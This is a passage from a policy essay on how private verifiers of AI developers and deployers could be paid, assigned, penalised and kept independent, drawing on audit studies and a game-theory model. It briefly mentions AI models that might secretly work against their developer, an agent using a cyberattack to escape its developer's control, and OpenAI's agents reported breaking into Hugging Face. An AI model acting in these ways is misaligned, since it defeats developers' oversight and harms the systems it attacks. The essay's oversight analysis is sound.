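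A partial suspension can also keep a verifier in business. In 2015 the SEC suspended S&P for a year from rating one type of commercial mortgage security, while other agencies continued to rate those securities. A government could similarly stop a verifier from assessing biological risks but let it keep assessing cyberattack risks. Another verifier would have to do the biological work, but it would need far fewer people than if it took over the whole client.

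With three verifiers, these lesser penalties are the most credible response to ordinary failings, because officials can use them without having to move two developers to another verifier. They do little about leniency that officials seldom detect, and they are inadequate for a verifier whose leaders and methods are thoroughly unreliable.

### Could the government run the verifier for a while?

The government could appoint a temporary administrator to run a verifier in that condition. The owners and managers would lose control, but the staff, tests and contracts would stay in place. Authorities already deal with some failed banks this way, so that customers can use their accounts while officials look for a buyer.

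Temporary administration suits a small market because no rival has to absorb any clients. It need not cost the public much either. In the worked example, fees from two or three clients would cover the verifier's costs, as long as the law kept those clients from leaving.

The staff would be harder to keep than the clients. A verifier might employ only 30 to 50 people, many of whom could get a better-paid job at a frontier developer within weeks. The administrator would also have to understand the work well enough to correct it, and few people in government do. A government might therefore need to offer retention bonuses and find an administrator in advance.

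Losing control of the verifier would hurt investors who hoped to profit from it, but a non-profit such as METR has no shareholders. Its managers would lose their jobs and influence, which may matter a great deal to people who joined because they care about safety. Combining administration with penalties for the individuals responsible would still be wise.

Eventually the administrator would have to hand the verifier to somebody else. The most capable buyer would probably be one of its two rivals, and a sale to either would leave only two verifiers. If nobody else wanted to buy it, the government might end up running it permanently. Hadfield and Clark warn that politicians may try to push private regulators aside after a serious accident, and that companies will cooperate less with regulators if they expect this. A fixed time limit on administration would offer some reassurance, but only if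 the government had a plausible buyer when it expired.

When there are three verifiers, temporary administration can keep the assessments going for some months and makes the threat to remove the owners much more credible, but it does not provide a new verifier.

### Paying for a spare

A government could instead license an extra verifier in advance and pay it to be ready to take over the clients of any verifier that loses its licence. Officials would then have less reason to spare a verifier that deserves to close, because they would know where its clients would go.

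Keeping a standby verifier ready would be expensive because it has most of the fixed costs of a working one. If it had no clients and its fixed costs of $30 million a year were split equally among the five developers, each would pay $6 million a year, or 30% on top of a $20 million fee. That is about 0.01% of Anthropic's reported revenue, but no developer would pay it voluntarily, so the government would have to charge a levy or use public money.

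A standby team that only waited would soon fall behind, because it would have no recent experience inside a frontier developer and good researchers would not stay long in a job with nothing to do. The government could keep the team busy by having it repeat a sample of other verifiers' assessments. This would also show whether those verifiers had missed anything, which would increase the chance of catching a lenient one. The team would have to turn down consulting work for developers, because a conflict of interest could make it useless when a client needed it.

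OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire show how a developer might help prepare a replacement verifier, since all four will learn something about how the company works. But ITPro describes a different task for each. Apollo, for example, will look for models that might secretly work against their developer, while METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Any of the four would need more people, and skills in several other fields, before it could take over a complete assessment.

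If three verifiers already share five developers, a government could struggle to find a fourth to keep in reserve, because there are so few plausible candidates. It might do better to license two working verifiers and keep the third on standby, although developers would then have fewer to choose from. After the standby replaced a failed verifier, the government would need to find another standby before it could again threaten to withdraw a licence.

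## Can rules on payment, assignment and market share make up for too few clients?

A government can write rules to keep several verifiers in business and to protect them from pressure from their clients. When there are few clients, these aims conflict, because each extra verifier makes the others more dependent on the clients they have. Each rule can be tested on the worked example, in which five developers each pay $20 million a year. A verifier has fixed costs of $30 million and spends another $5 million on each client, so it needs two clients to break even.

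### Limits on market share and income

Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could limit each regulator's share of the market. With five equal developers, each client is 20% of the market, so a 50% limit would allow each verifier at most two clients. The developers would then need at least three verifiers, and the one with a single client could survive only if that client paid $35 million. A 60% limit would allow the three-two split that the market can already support. It would stop one verifier from taking all five clients, but it would not provide money for a rival. If no rival appeared, two developers would have no verifier and could not obey the law.

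Rules can also limit how much of a verifier's income comes from one client. The international code of ethics for accountants has such a rule for auditors of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. If one such client provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before giving its opinion. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally resign.

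Even a verifier that served all five developers would get 20% of its fees from each if they paid equally, which is over the accountants' limit. To comply, it would need $33 million a year from other customers, and a verifier with three developers would need $73 million. The accountants' code lets a firm keep a client above the limit when that is in the public interest, for instance if the client has no suitable alternative. With so few verifiers, developers could claim that exception most of the time.

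A looser limit still requires more clients than the market has:

clients each verifier needs = 1 ÷ income limit, rounded up

| Most income allowed from one client | Clients each verifier needs | Verifiers that five developers support | Developers needed for two verifiers | Developers needed for three verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7 | none | 14 | 21 |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 34% | 3 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
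| 50% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Under a 25% limit, a verifier would need at least four clients, so five developers with one verifier each can support only one verifier. The developers would then have no other verifier to switch to, even though the rule is meant to make verifiers independent. If the government also limited each verifier's market share to 50%, no verifier could comply, because it could have at most two of the five developers as clients.

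The table assumes that all developers pay the same. If the largest paid $40 million, two others paid $20 million each and the remaining two paid $10 million each, the largest would provide 40% of a monopolist's income.

Verifiers could formally meet an income limit by earning enough from outside the group of developers. A large consultancy would pass easily, and a smaller verifier might pass by selling to companies that deploy AI. A new specialist firm would fail because its first developer would provide nearly all its income. METR would pass because it takes no fees from developers, even though it relies on them for access and computing credit. An income limit would thus favour large, diversified firms and leave developers with any power they have over verifiers through means other than fees.

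### Rotation and the audits in Gujarat

A rotation rule would make every developer change its verifier after a set number of years, which would reduce what a verifier can lose by refusing a favour. A client that contributes $15 million a year is worth $150 million if it might stay for ten years, but at most $45 million if it has to leave after three. The next verifier may also find what the previous one missed.

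With only two verifiers, however, a developer that rotates away from one must go to the other and can return three years later, so each verifier still has a reason to stay on good terms with every developer. Rotation also adds costs. If learning how a developer works costs $9 million, changing verifiers every three years adds $3 million a year per developer, and a verifier that was just breaking even would have to raise its fee.

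The Indian state of Gujarat already had a rotation rule for auditors when Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a more thorough reform in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Under the rotation rule, an audit firm could serve the same factory for no more than three years in a row. Its teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and they could lose that certificate for a false report.

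Factories nevertheless paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Evidently, then, many auditors did not take all the measurements. Rotation did little to prevent this because factories still chose the next auditor. A reputation for leniency therefore helped an audit firm win new clients as well as keep old ones.

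The economists randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
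4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also repeated some readings at factories under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had placed 73% of the factories just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

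The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80% across all the pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come from better auditors joining the scheme.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution from factories under the new rules was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. The dirtiest factories made almost all the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for some of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

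The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories could shop for a lenient one. Assigned auditors could not do the work if the fee were too low, and without rechecks they could keep a higher fee without doing it.

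According to 3ie (2019), a non-profit that helped to fund the research, the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, also describes the 2015 reform in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reform's adoption shows that a government can run such a system, but the benefits were measured over only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

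### What would carry over to five developers?

Taking away the developer's choice of verifier would help regardless of how many developers there are. A developer that cannot dismiss its verifier cannot threaten to withdraw the fee or shop for a favourable opinion. The FRONTIER Act leaves the choice of IVO to the developer, so this would be a large change to the bill. It would also be unusual elsewhere. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

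Random assignment would need some adjustment with so few developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and it allocated factories according to each firm's capacity. If a government assigned each of five developers to one of two verifiers by coin toss, there would be a 38% chance that one verifier received fewer than two clients and made a loss. The government could instead fix the split at three and two, and draw lots to decide which developers went to which verifier.

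A developer would still know that its verifier would be one of two, and it could try to win favor with both by offering their staff jobs or buying other services from them. It would also control access to its models and records. Assignment helps a verifier insist on access without fear of dismissal, but the law would still have to specify what the developer must provide.

Reassigning verifiers every year would waste time, because a new verifier takes months to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this kind of learning takes a lot of time or effort. With a term of three to five years, verifiers would have to start over less often, and the developer could not shorten the term by complaining about a report.

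Setting the fee is harder for AI than for pollution. In Gujarat, researchers estimated the cost of an audit from the regulator's list of charges for taking and analysing samples. Frontier verification has no such price list, and the work changes with every generation of models. A government should risk setting the fee too high rather than too low, because overpaying would waste only a small amount by a developer's standards, while underpaying could lead to cheap and partly invented audits like Gujarat's.

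Rechecks would work for some of a verifier's work. If a government repeated 20% of complete assessments, it would recheck only one developer a year and learn very little about the other verifier. It could instead repeat 20% of the tests at every developer. Suppose each assessment includes 200 tests and a verifier has misreported one in ten. Repeating 40 of them would give the government a 99% chance of finding at least one false result.

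A second team can repeat a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, much as a college engineer can take another sample of waste water. A verifier's judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate is harder to recheck, because two honest experts may disagree and no measurement can settle which is right. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to make many such judgements. The Gujarat results are therefore most relevant to dishonest or careless measurement, and are weaker evidence that assignment and rechecks would improve judgement.

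### Paying fixed costs from a common fund

A common fund that collects the developers' fees could pay each verifier's fixed costs directly and add a smaller payment for each client. A verifier's survival would then depend much less on how many clients it has.

| How verifiers are paid | Verifiers supported | Cost per developer | What a verifier loses if one client leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers pay $20m each | 2 | $20m | $15m |
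| Fund pays fixed costs, plus $5m per client | 3 | $23m | nothing |
| Fund pays fixed costs, plus $7m per client | 3 | $25m | $2m |

The last column shows the loss after subtracting the $5 million the verifier no longer spends on that client. If each developer pays $3 million more, the fund supports a third verifier, and verifiers no longer lose money by offending a client. This is much cheaper than making a lone client pay $35 million to keep its verifier open.

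But the $15 million that a verifier could lose if a developer leaves is also what it could gain by winning a client with a better method. Hadfield and Clark rely on that potential gain to attract investment. Under a fund that leaves verifiers no better off for having a client, they are independent of developers but have little financial reason to improve. Paying them $7 million per client restores some of that reason, along with some of the developers' leverage. The government can choose the amount, but as long as developers choose their verifiers, it cannot strengthen the incentive to improve without also giving developers more leverage.

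The fund would also have to decide which costs to cover. If it paid whatever a verifier spent, the verifier would have no reason to keep its costs down, but to set a fixed sum, officials would need to know what good verification costs. They would have to limit the number of verifiers too, since each new one would add at least $30 million to the bill.

### Should verifiers earn more for finding problems?

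A fund could tie some of its payments to results instead of client numbers. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two ways of doing this. In its model, a private regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. AI companies see that decision, then choose whether to develop their systems safely or to skip precautions and move faster. The companies are racing for a large prize, so skipping precautions can benefit a company even when it risks a disaster.

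A company in the model can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its regulator has invested. In the main example, investing costs the regulator 1 unit of profit and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A regulator that has not invested catches none. When a regulator catches a company, it slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

Under a "bounty" scheme, the government pays the regulator 1.2 units only if the regulator catches an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant" scheme, the government pays the 1.2 units in advance and takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The table shows the regulator's profit in the example.

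| What the companies do | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, it does not | Vigilant, regulator invests | Vigilant, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Regulators profit from investing only under the vigilant scheme, and only when companies respond to it. The bounty fails because good testing scares companies into behaving safely, which leaves the regulator with no bounty to collect. The regulator then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. The vigilant scheme pays for deterrence, so a regulator can earn money even in a year when it catches no one.

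Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that occasionally tried a new strategy or copied a more successful rival. Where risks were high enough for society to want safety but companies preferred speed, the bounty had almost no effect. The vigilant scheme led many regulators to invest and many companies to become safe, although some regulators lapsed once their clients had behaved well for a while.

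A population of 50 poorly describes a market with two verifiers and five developers. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the large companies building language models may plan ahead instead of learning by imitation, but consider their method a useful first approximation. Their main result does not depend on the population, because they also derive it for a single regulator that anticipates companies' responses. Five developers would probably know very well how thorough their verifiers were, which fits the assumption that companies observe the regulator's choice.

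The model's greater limitation is that it leaves out regulators' dependence on their clients. It matches companies with regulators and has the government pay the reward, so no company can punish its regulator by leaving. It also leaves out companies that reward their regulators for approval. Bova and colleagues expect such collusion to be harder when there are many regulators, but that is little reassurance when there are only two. Their results apply better to a system with assigned regulators and a common fund than to a market in which developers choose and pay their regulators.

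The vigilant scheme has the same problem as fines because it also relies on the government to discover what the regulator missed. If good testing costs a verifier an extra $10 million a year and officials discover only one failure in ten, the verifier must stand to lose more than $100 million, which is more than any verifier in the worked example earns in a year. The fund could build up a larger deposit by holding back some of its payments for several years, but the verifier would need enough capital to operate until it received them.

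Rechecks therefore matter for any payment by results, because they raise the chance of discovery. Gujarat's pay formula also avoided the weakness of a bounty. It rewarded auditors for matching the engineers' readings, so they gained nothing by inventing violations at a clean factory.

### Shared facilities and separate specialists

A public test facility could reduce the fixed costs that keep new verifiers out. It might own the secure computers, maintain the tests and pay skilled people to take them for comparison. If it covered $20 million of each verifier's $30 million in fixed costs, a verifier could stay open with one client paying $20 million, and five verifiers could survive.

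The American government has considered parts of this. Hadfield and Clark write that a 2023 executive order told the Department of Energy to develop evaluation tools and test facilities for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. President Trump's administration rescinded the order in January 2025, but its AI plan later that year recommended supporting an "AI evaluations ecosystem".

Cheaper entry would not make verifiers independent, because each of the five would have only one developer as a client. That developer would provide all of the verifier's income unless the verifier had other customers. The verifiers would also have less to compete on, because the public facility would own most of the methods. A facility would be most useful if it provided secure computing and basic tests and left verifiers to develop their own ways to look for unfamiliar dangers.

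Licensing specialists is another way to create more verifiers. A developer might hire one for biological weapons, one for cyberattacks and one for the security of its own systems. Suppose each field accounts for a third of both the fee and the costs. A specialist would then have fixed costs of $10 million, and each client would contribute $5 million towards them, so it would need two clients, as a general verifier does. Five developers could support six specialist firms, but still only two in each field.

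Specialists could not share some costs, because each would need its own secure premises and people who understood the developer's systems. If these raised a specialist's fixed costs to $14 million, it would need three clients, and each field would have room for only one firm.

Specialists have two advantages. A cyber specialist can sell to banks and software companies, and a biology specialist can sell to laboratories, so each may find it easier than a general verifier to stay below an income limit. A developer that wanted lenient treatment on every risk would also have to influence three firms. But specialists can miss dangers that involve more than one field. An AI agent might use a cyberattack to escape its developer's control, and each firm could assume that another was checking for this, so one firm or a government official would still have to assess all the risks together.

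### Would a world market supply more clients?

Hadfield and Clark illustrate the global market they hope for with seven regulators of facial recognition. Three check training data, three run statistical tests on the finished product, and one uses panels of people to judge whether the product treats different groups fairly. In their example, Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the one that uses panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the three that check training data.

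A facial recognition company can choose a regulator based on where it wants to sell. If it hires a training-data regulator, it can sell in Canada and Japan. If it hires a statistical regulator, it can sell in all three countries. Governments keep their own standards, and companies don't have to take separate tests in each country.

Frontier developers generally want to sell everywhere, so they would have good reason to choose one of the three statistical regulators. The other four would struggle. Five developers could not support seven regulators anyway if each hired only one. In this case, a global market could leave fewer regulators in business than several national markets would, because developers would value a widely licensed regulator over one with a better method but fewer licences.

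Disagreement between countries could have the opposite effect. If the United States and the European Union refused to license the same verifiers, each developer would need two, which would double the number of contracts. But developers would have to pay for the duplicate tests that a global market is supposed to spare them.

A world market could also bring in a few more developers. Mistral, for example, would be a sixth client. If it paid the full $20 million, a third verifier could break even. But a smaller company would probably pay less. If it paid $8 million, only $3 million would be left after the cost of serving it, and a verifier with one large client and one small one would fall $12 million short of breaking even.

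Chinese developers would add the most clients. If five joined the market and paid the same fee, there would be ten clients, which could support five verifiers instead of two. But the same organisation would then have to examine the internal models and security of both American and Chinese companies. Either government might forbid this for fear that the verifier would leak secrets or help the other side steal them. Hadfield and Clark note that Chinese law gives the Communist Party a presence inside private companies, which would add to American worries.

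Hadfield and Clark see regulatory markets as a way around the disagreement between the two countries, because each government could license only the regulators it trusted. But if each licensed different ones, there would be two markets, each with five developers and room for two regulators, and an American developer would have no more choice than before.

A foreign verifier could still run some tests on a public model without seeing anything secret. China's standards for generative AI, for example, require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer. The income from tests like these might help the verifier cover the cost of its general test suite, but it would not pay for people with the experience and clearance to work inside a frontier developer.

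### Two verifiers for every developer

Since new developers are hard to find, a government could require each existing developer to use two verifiers. If both verifiers served all five developers, they would cost $110 million a year in total, or $22 million per developer. That is only 10% more than the fee for a single assessment in the worked example, because most of a verifier's costs are fixed and more clients would share them. Each developer would provide 20% of each verifier's income, so both verifiers could comply with a 25% limit.

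Requiring two assessments also makes opinion shopping harder. If each verifier has a 20% chance of approving a borderline model and they judge independently, a developer that needs both approvals has a 4% chance of getting them, compared with 36% if it can try both and needs only one. The same rule would delay some safe models, since one that each verifier has a 90% chance of approving would have an 81% chance of getting both approvals. When the verifiers disagree, a government could instead examine the model more closely rather than block it.

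Using three verifiers, paid from a common fund and assigned in pairs, would also make it easier for the government to withdraw a licence. Each developer would have two verifiers, making ten assessments in total, divided four, three and three. These would cost $140 million, or $28 million per developer. If one verifier lost its licence, every developer would still have at least one that knew its systems, and the government would have time to arrange the missing second assessments.

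These verifiers would compete on how well they find problems, whereas Hadfield and Clark's private regulators are supposed to offer equal quality and compete on cost. The fund would set the verifiers' price, and the government could compare two reports on the same model. A verifier that kept missing what its partner found could receive fewer developers in the next assignment. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to improve, even though developers have little reason to pay for better detection.

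The comparison would be imperfect, because a verifier could exaggerate minor problems to look thorough, as it could with a bounty. Officials would have to check whether the problems were real. They would also have to keep each verifier from seeing its partner's conclusions too early, or one might copy the other.

The arrangement would replace a few powerful buyers with one. The government would choose the verifiers, set their pay and decide how many developers to assign to each. A government that wanted its national companies to move faster could favour the verifiers that raised fewer objections, and one with a grudge against a developer could favour those that raised more. Five-year terms and a budget that ministers could not cut midway would protect a verifier for a while, but it would still need the same government to renew its term.

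## Do competing private regulators suit companies that deploy AI better?

Frontier developers are too few to support many private regulators, but deployers, the companies that use AI models or build products on them, are numerous. About 22% of American firms use AI, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to Census Bureau figures discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). The United States has about six million firms with employees, so more than a million use AI. Some uses, such as a bakery writing its menu with a chatbot, hardly need a regulator. But if a law covered only 1% of the firms that use AI, such as those whose AI affects people's jobs, loans, health or safety, private regulators would have over 10,000 possible clients.

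Most of Hadfield and Clark's examples are deployers. Besides self-driving cars, they discuss banks, employers that use AI to choose staff, and drones with facial recognition. In the banking example, a private regulator might automatically sample a bank's transactions to check how well its AI systems perform. The government might set a minimum level of access to credit for consumers. It could also audit random transactions from each regulator's clients to see how much money laundering went undetected.

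### What changes with 10,000 clients?

The table compares the worked example of five developers with an equally invented market of 10,000 deployers.

| | Five developers | 10,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per client | $20 million | $30,000 |
| Cost of serving each client | $5 million | $10,000 |
| A verifier's fixed costs | $30 million | $2 million |
| Clients needed to break even | 2 | 100 |
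| Verifiers that can survive | 2 | 100 |
| Income lost if one client leaves | a third or a half | 1% |

Price competition would probably reduce the number of verifiers, as it seems to have done with tyre dealers in small towns. But even ten verifiers would give deployers plenty of choice, and if one lost its licence, the other nine could take over its clients.

The fixed costs are lower partly because deployers use AI for similar tasks. A verifier that has written software to compare how often a hiring tool selects men and women can run it on the next employer's records with few changes. Lenders can likewise share a test for unfair loan refusals, and car companies can share a method for finding dangerous driving patterns.

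Harms from deployed AI are also easier to count. Suppose each client of a careful verifier has a 1% chance of a serious incident in any year, and each client of a lenient verifier has a 3% chance. If each verifier has 200 clients, the careful verifier's clients would have an average of two incidents a year and the lenient verifier's clients would have six. The chance that the lenient verifier's clients would have more incidents is about 90% in the first year and 99% over three years.

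This comparison is fair only if the verifiers have similar clients. A verifier that specialised in hospitals might see more serious incidents than one that specialised in online shops, however careful it was. The government also has to hear about the harm, which may be harder to notice than a car crash. A rejected job applicant, for example, seldom knows whether a biased tool was responsible.

### How medical-device auditing grew

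Clark and Hadfield cite the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which shows how a market with many clients can develop. A manufacturer hires one private auditor, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the auditor's report. The auditor checks the manufacturer's quality management, meaning how it controls production, deals with faults and reports injuries.

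Few manufacturers joined while the programme was a voluntary pilot. Halfway through the three-year pilot, the regulators had recruited 45 of the 330 they wanted, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*. When the pilot ended in 2016, 158 manufacturing sites were taking part, according to Medtech Insight's *More Manufacturers Sign Up For Single Audits As MDSAP Becomes Operational*. By September 2025, 15 auditing organisations covered over 7,500 sites, according to the FDA's *CDRH International Harmonization Annual Assessment Fiscal Year 2025*. That is an average of about 500 sites per organisation, although some manufacturers own several sites.

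Canada probably caused much of this growth. It ended its own audit scheme in 2019 (Bouchra, 2026, *Medical Device Single Audit Program*), and manufacturers that wanted a Canadian device licence then had to use the international one. Clark and Hadfield report that participation rose more than tenfold in the 20 months to August 2018, when manufacturers could already see the change coming. Canada is still the only member that makes the audit compulsory, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL. But a manufacturer that joins to sell in Canada must also have the auditor cover the requirements of any other member country where it sells.

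One medium-sized country therefore created steady work for auditors serving five countries. A large American state might do the same for auditors of AI deployers if it made verification compulsory. The voluntary pilot's results are a bad sign for schemes like California's SB 813, which companies are free to ignore.

The programme's growth shows that its audits are in demand, but not that they make devices safer. In 2019, Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge. They also acknowledged that the governments set the standards, which may be highly prescriptive. The auditors therefore have less room to compete by inventing better methods than they would in a regulatory market.

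A large number of clients doesn't guarantee much choice of regulator either. Clark and Hadfield's other encouraging example is legal services in England and Wales, where a public board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers. Nine of these bodies regulate individual lawyers, but the first ones included the professions' old governing bodies, reorganised to separate regulation from lobbying. A lawyer's regulator still depends largely on their branch of the profession.

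### Who checks deployers now?

Several kinds of verifier already serve deployers. Certification firms such as BSI and Schellman audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what records they keep. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the certifiers since July 2025. Certification covers a company's procedures, so a company can earn a certificate without an outsider testing whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice.

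The AIUC-1 standard for AI agents involves more direct testing. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that announced $15 million of funding in July 2025. An auditor reviews a company's controls, and testers regularly try to make its agent leak data or take harmful actions. AIUC links the certificate to insurance against losses the agent causes, which gives companies a commercial reason to pay for the tests.

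New York City went further with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 0.75. American agencies that enforce employment discrimination law often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city sets no minimum ratio and does not license the auditors.

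In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and applicant notices from 13.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

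Almost all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This might be because most hiring tools treat applicants fairly, or because employers with bad results stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply, and so published nothing.

The city made little effort to find out. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

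Local Law 144 shows that companies using AI can far outnumber those that hire a verifier. It is not a full regulatory market, because the city neither sets an outcome nor licenses private regulators. A law for deployers would need to define clearly which uses it covers and require someone to look for companies that ignore it.

### Why did New York's garages pass cars that should have failed?

New York State's market for car emissions tests has thousands of licensed private testers and millions of clients, unlike the frontier AI market. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied all 28 million computer-based tests that 11,423 facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010. Most were garages, petrol stations and car dealers, which also hoped to sell customers repairs.

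The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so facilities could compete by passing more cars but not by charging less. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year, and a regular customer might spend over $2,000 a year on servicing and repairs.

Bennett and colleagues counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the local area. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each extra rival nearby was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher, or roughly one more pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The increase was about three times as large for the first rival, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth.

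Busy areas might have had higher pass rates for reasons other than cheating, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. A mechanic could erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also reset some sensors' readiness signals. The rules allowed two missing signals for cars from model years before 2001 and only one for newer cars, which made older cars easier to pass dishonestly.

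| Cars or facilities | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby |
|---|---|
| Model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 percentage points |
| Model year 2001 or later | about zero |
| Established facilities | +0.07 points |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.29 points |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 points |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switched less often | no clear effect |

Competition was associated with higher pass rates where cheating was easier and where facilities had more to gain from it. New facilities, which had few customers and often closed within two years, responded most strongly. Fleet facilities, which tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when more facilities were nearby. Together these patterns make an innocent explanation unlikely, although the study was not an experiment.

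The facilities were lenient even though they didn't depend on any one client. They tested about 600 cars a year on average, so losing one customer would reduce their tests by less than 0.2%. DeAngelo's argument that many clients keep an auditor honest fails here because most car owners wanted a pass, and a reputation for leniency could attract them.

In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 facilities' licences and suspended 109. A market of this size makes it practical for a government to withdraw licences, but the lenient facilities evidently did not expect to be caught often enough to deter them.

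Some deployers have the same motives as the car owners. If a hiring tool is biased, the rejected applicants bear most of the harm, and the employer may want only a clean report. A shop whose AI agent can issue refunds has more reason to want a strict test, because it will lose money if fraudsters trick the agent. Many uses fall between these two. A hospital wants its diagnostic software to be accurate but may also want to avoid a finding that patients could use in court.

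Competition had almost no effect on leniency for newer cars, where the rules left less room to manipulate the test. A government could similarly try to limit leniency by prescribing how verifiers test hiring tools and by rechecking a random sample of results, as Gujarat did with pollution audits. However, detailed instructions would leave verifiers less freedom to develop better methods.

### What can't a deployer's verifier see?

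Most deployers rent a model over the internet and cannot examine its training data or trained parameters. A deployer's verifier can check the finished product: what instructions the deployer gives the model, which accounts and records the model can reach, and whether a person reviews its decisions. Much depends on these details. Hadfield and Clark point out that the designers of general-purpose AI cannot test every use, and that users may be too far removed from the design to see how a system could go wrong.

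Suppose training has left a model with a dangerous behaviour that appears once in 100,000 conversations. A deployer's verifier that tests 1,000 conversations has a 1% chance of seeing it. If 100 verifiers each tested 1,000 conversations, there would be a 63% chance that at least one saw it. But that verifier might dismiss a single odd result as a glitch. Even if it recognised the danger, its deployer could only add a filter, change models or complain to the developer.

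Some dangers arise before any deployer is involved. Checks on companies that rent OpenAI's models would not have stopped its agents from breaking into Hugging Face. They also would not help if thieves stole a model, or if a developer let unreliable agents run its own research. People can also ask a developer's own chatbot for help with a weapon, in which case the developer is the only company to regulate.

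Open models are an exception, because a deployer with enough expertise can examine or alter them. But a malicious user, who will not hire a verifier, can also remove the models' safeguards.

Shared models can also make incident counts a misleading measure of how strict a verifier is. A verifier's 200 clients may all build on the same three or four models, so one faulty update could cause incidents at dozens of them in the same week. The verifier would look lenient even if no check on its clients could have found the fault in time. Repeating the checks after every update would also be wasteful. If 10,000 deployers each paid $5,000 for new tests, they would spend $50 million, while a full assessment of the developer costs $20 million in the worked example.

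Deployers can put some pressure on developers through their contracts. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman, suggests that companies and governments could buy AI only from developers that an IVO had verified. A national government or a large bank might insist on verification, but a small company will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms.

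Hadfield and Freedman also propose licensing several IVOs for each type of claim about a developer's models, such as claims about child safety, self-harm or biological risk. Some of these harms are common enough to measure. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may have thousands of conversations about suicide every day, and a verifier could check how it handles a sample of them. How easily a government can catch a lenient verifier therefore depends largely on the type of harm, even when the client is a frontier developer. A verifier that lost a frontier developer as a client would still have very few others to replace it.

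### Could verifiers live on deployers and also examine developers?

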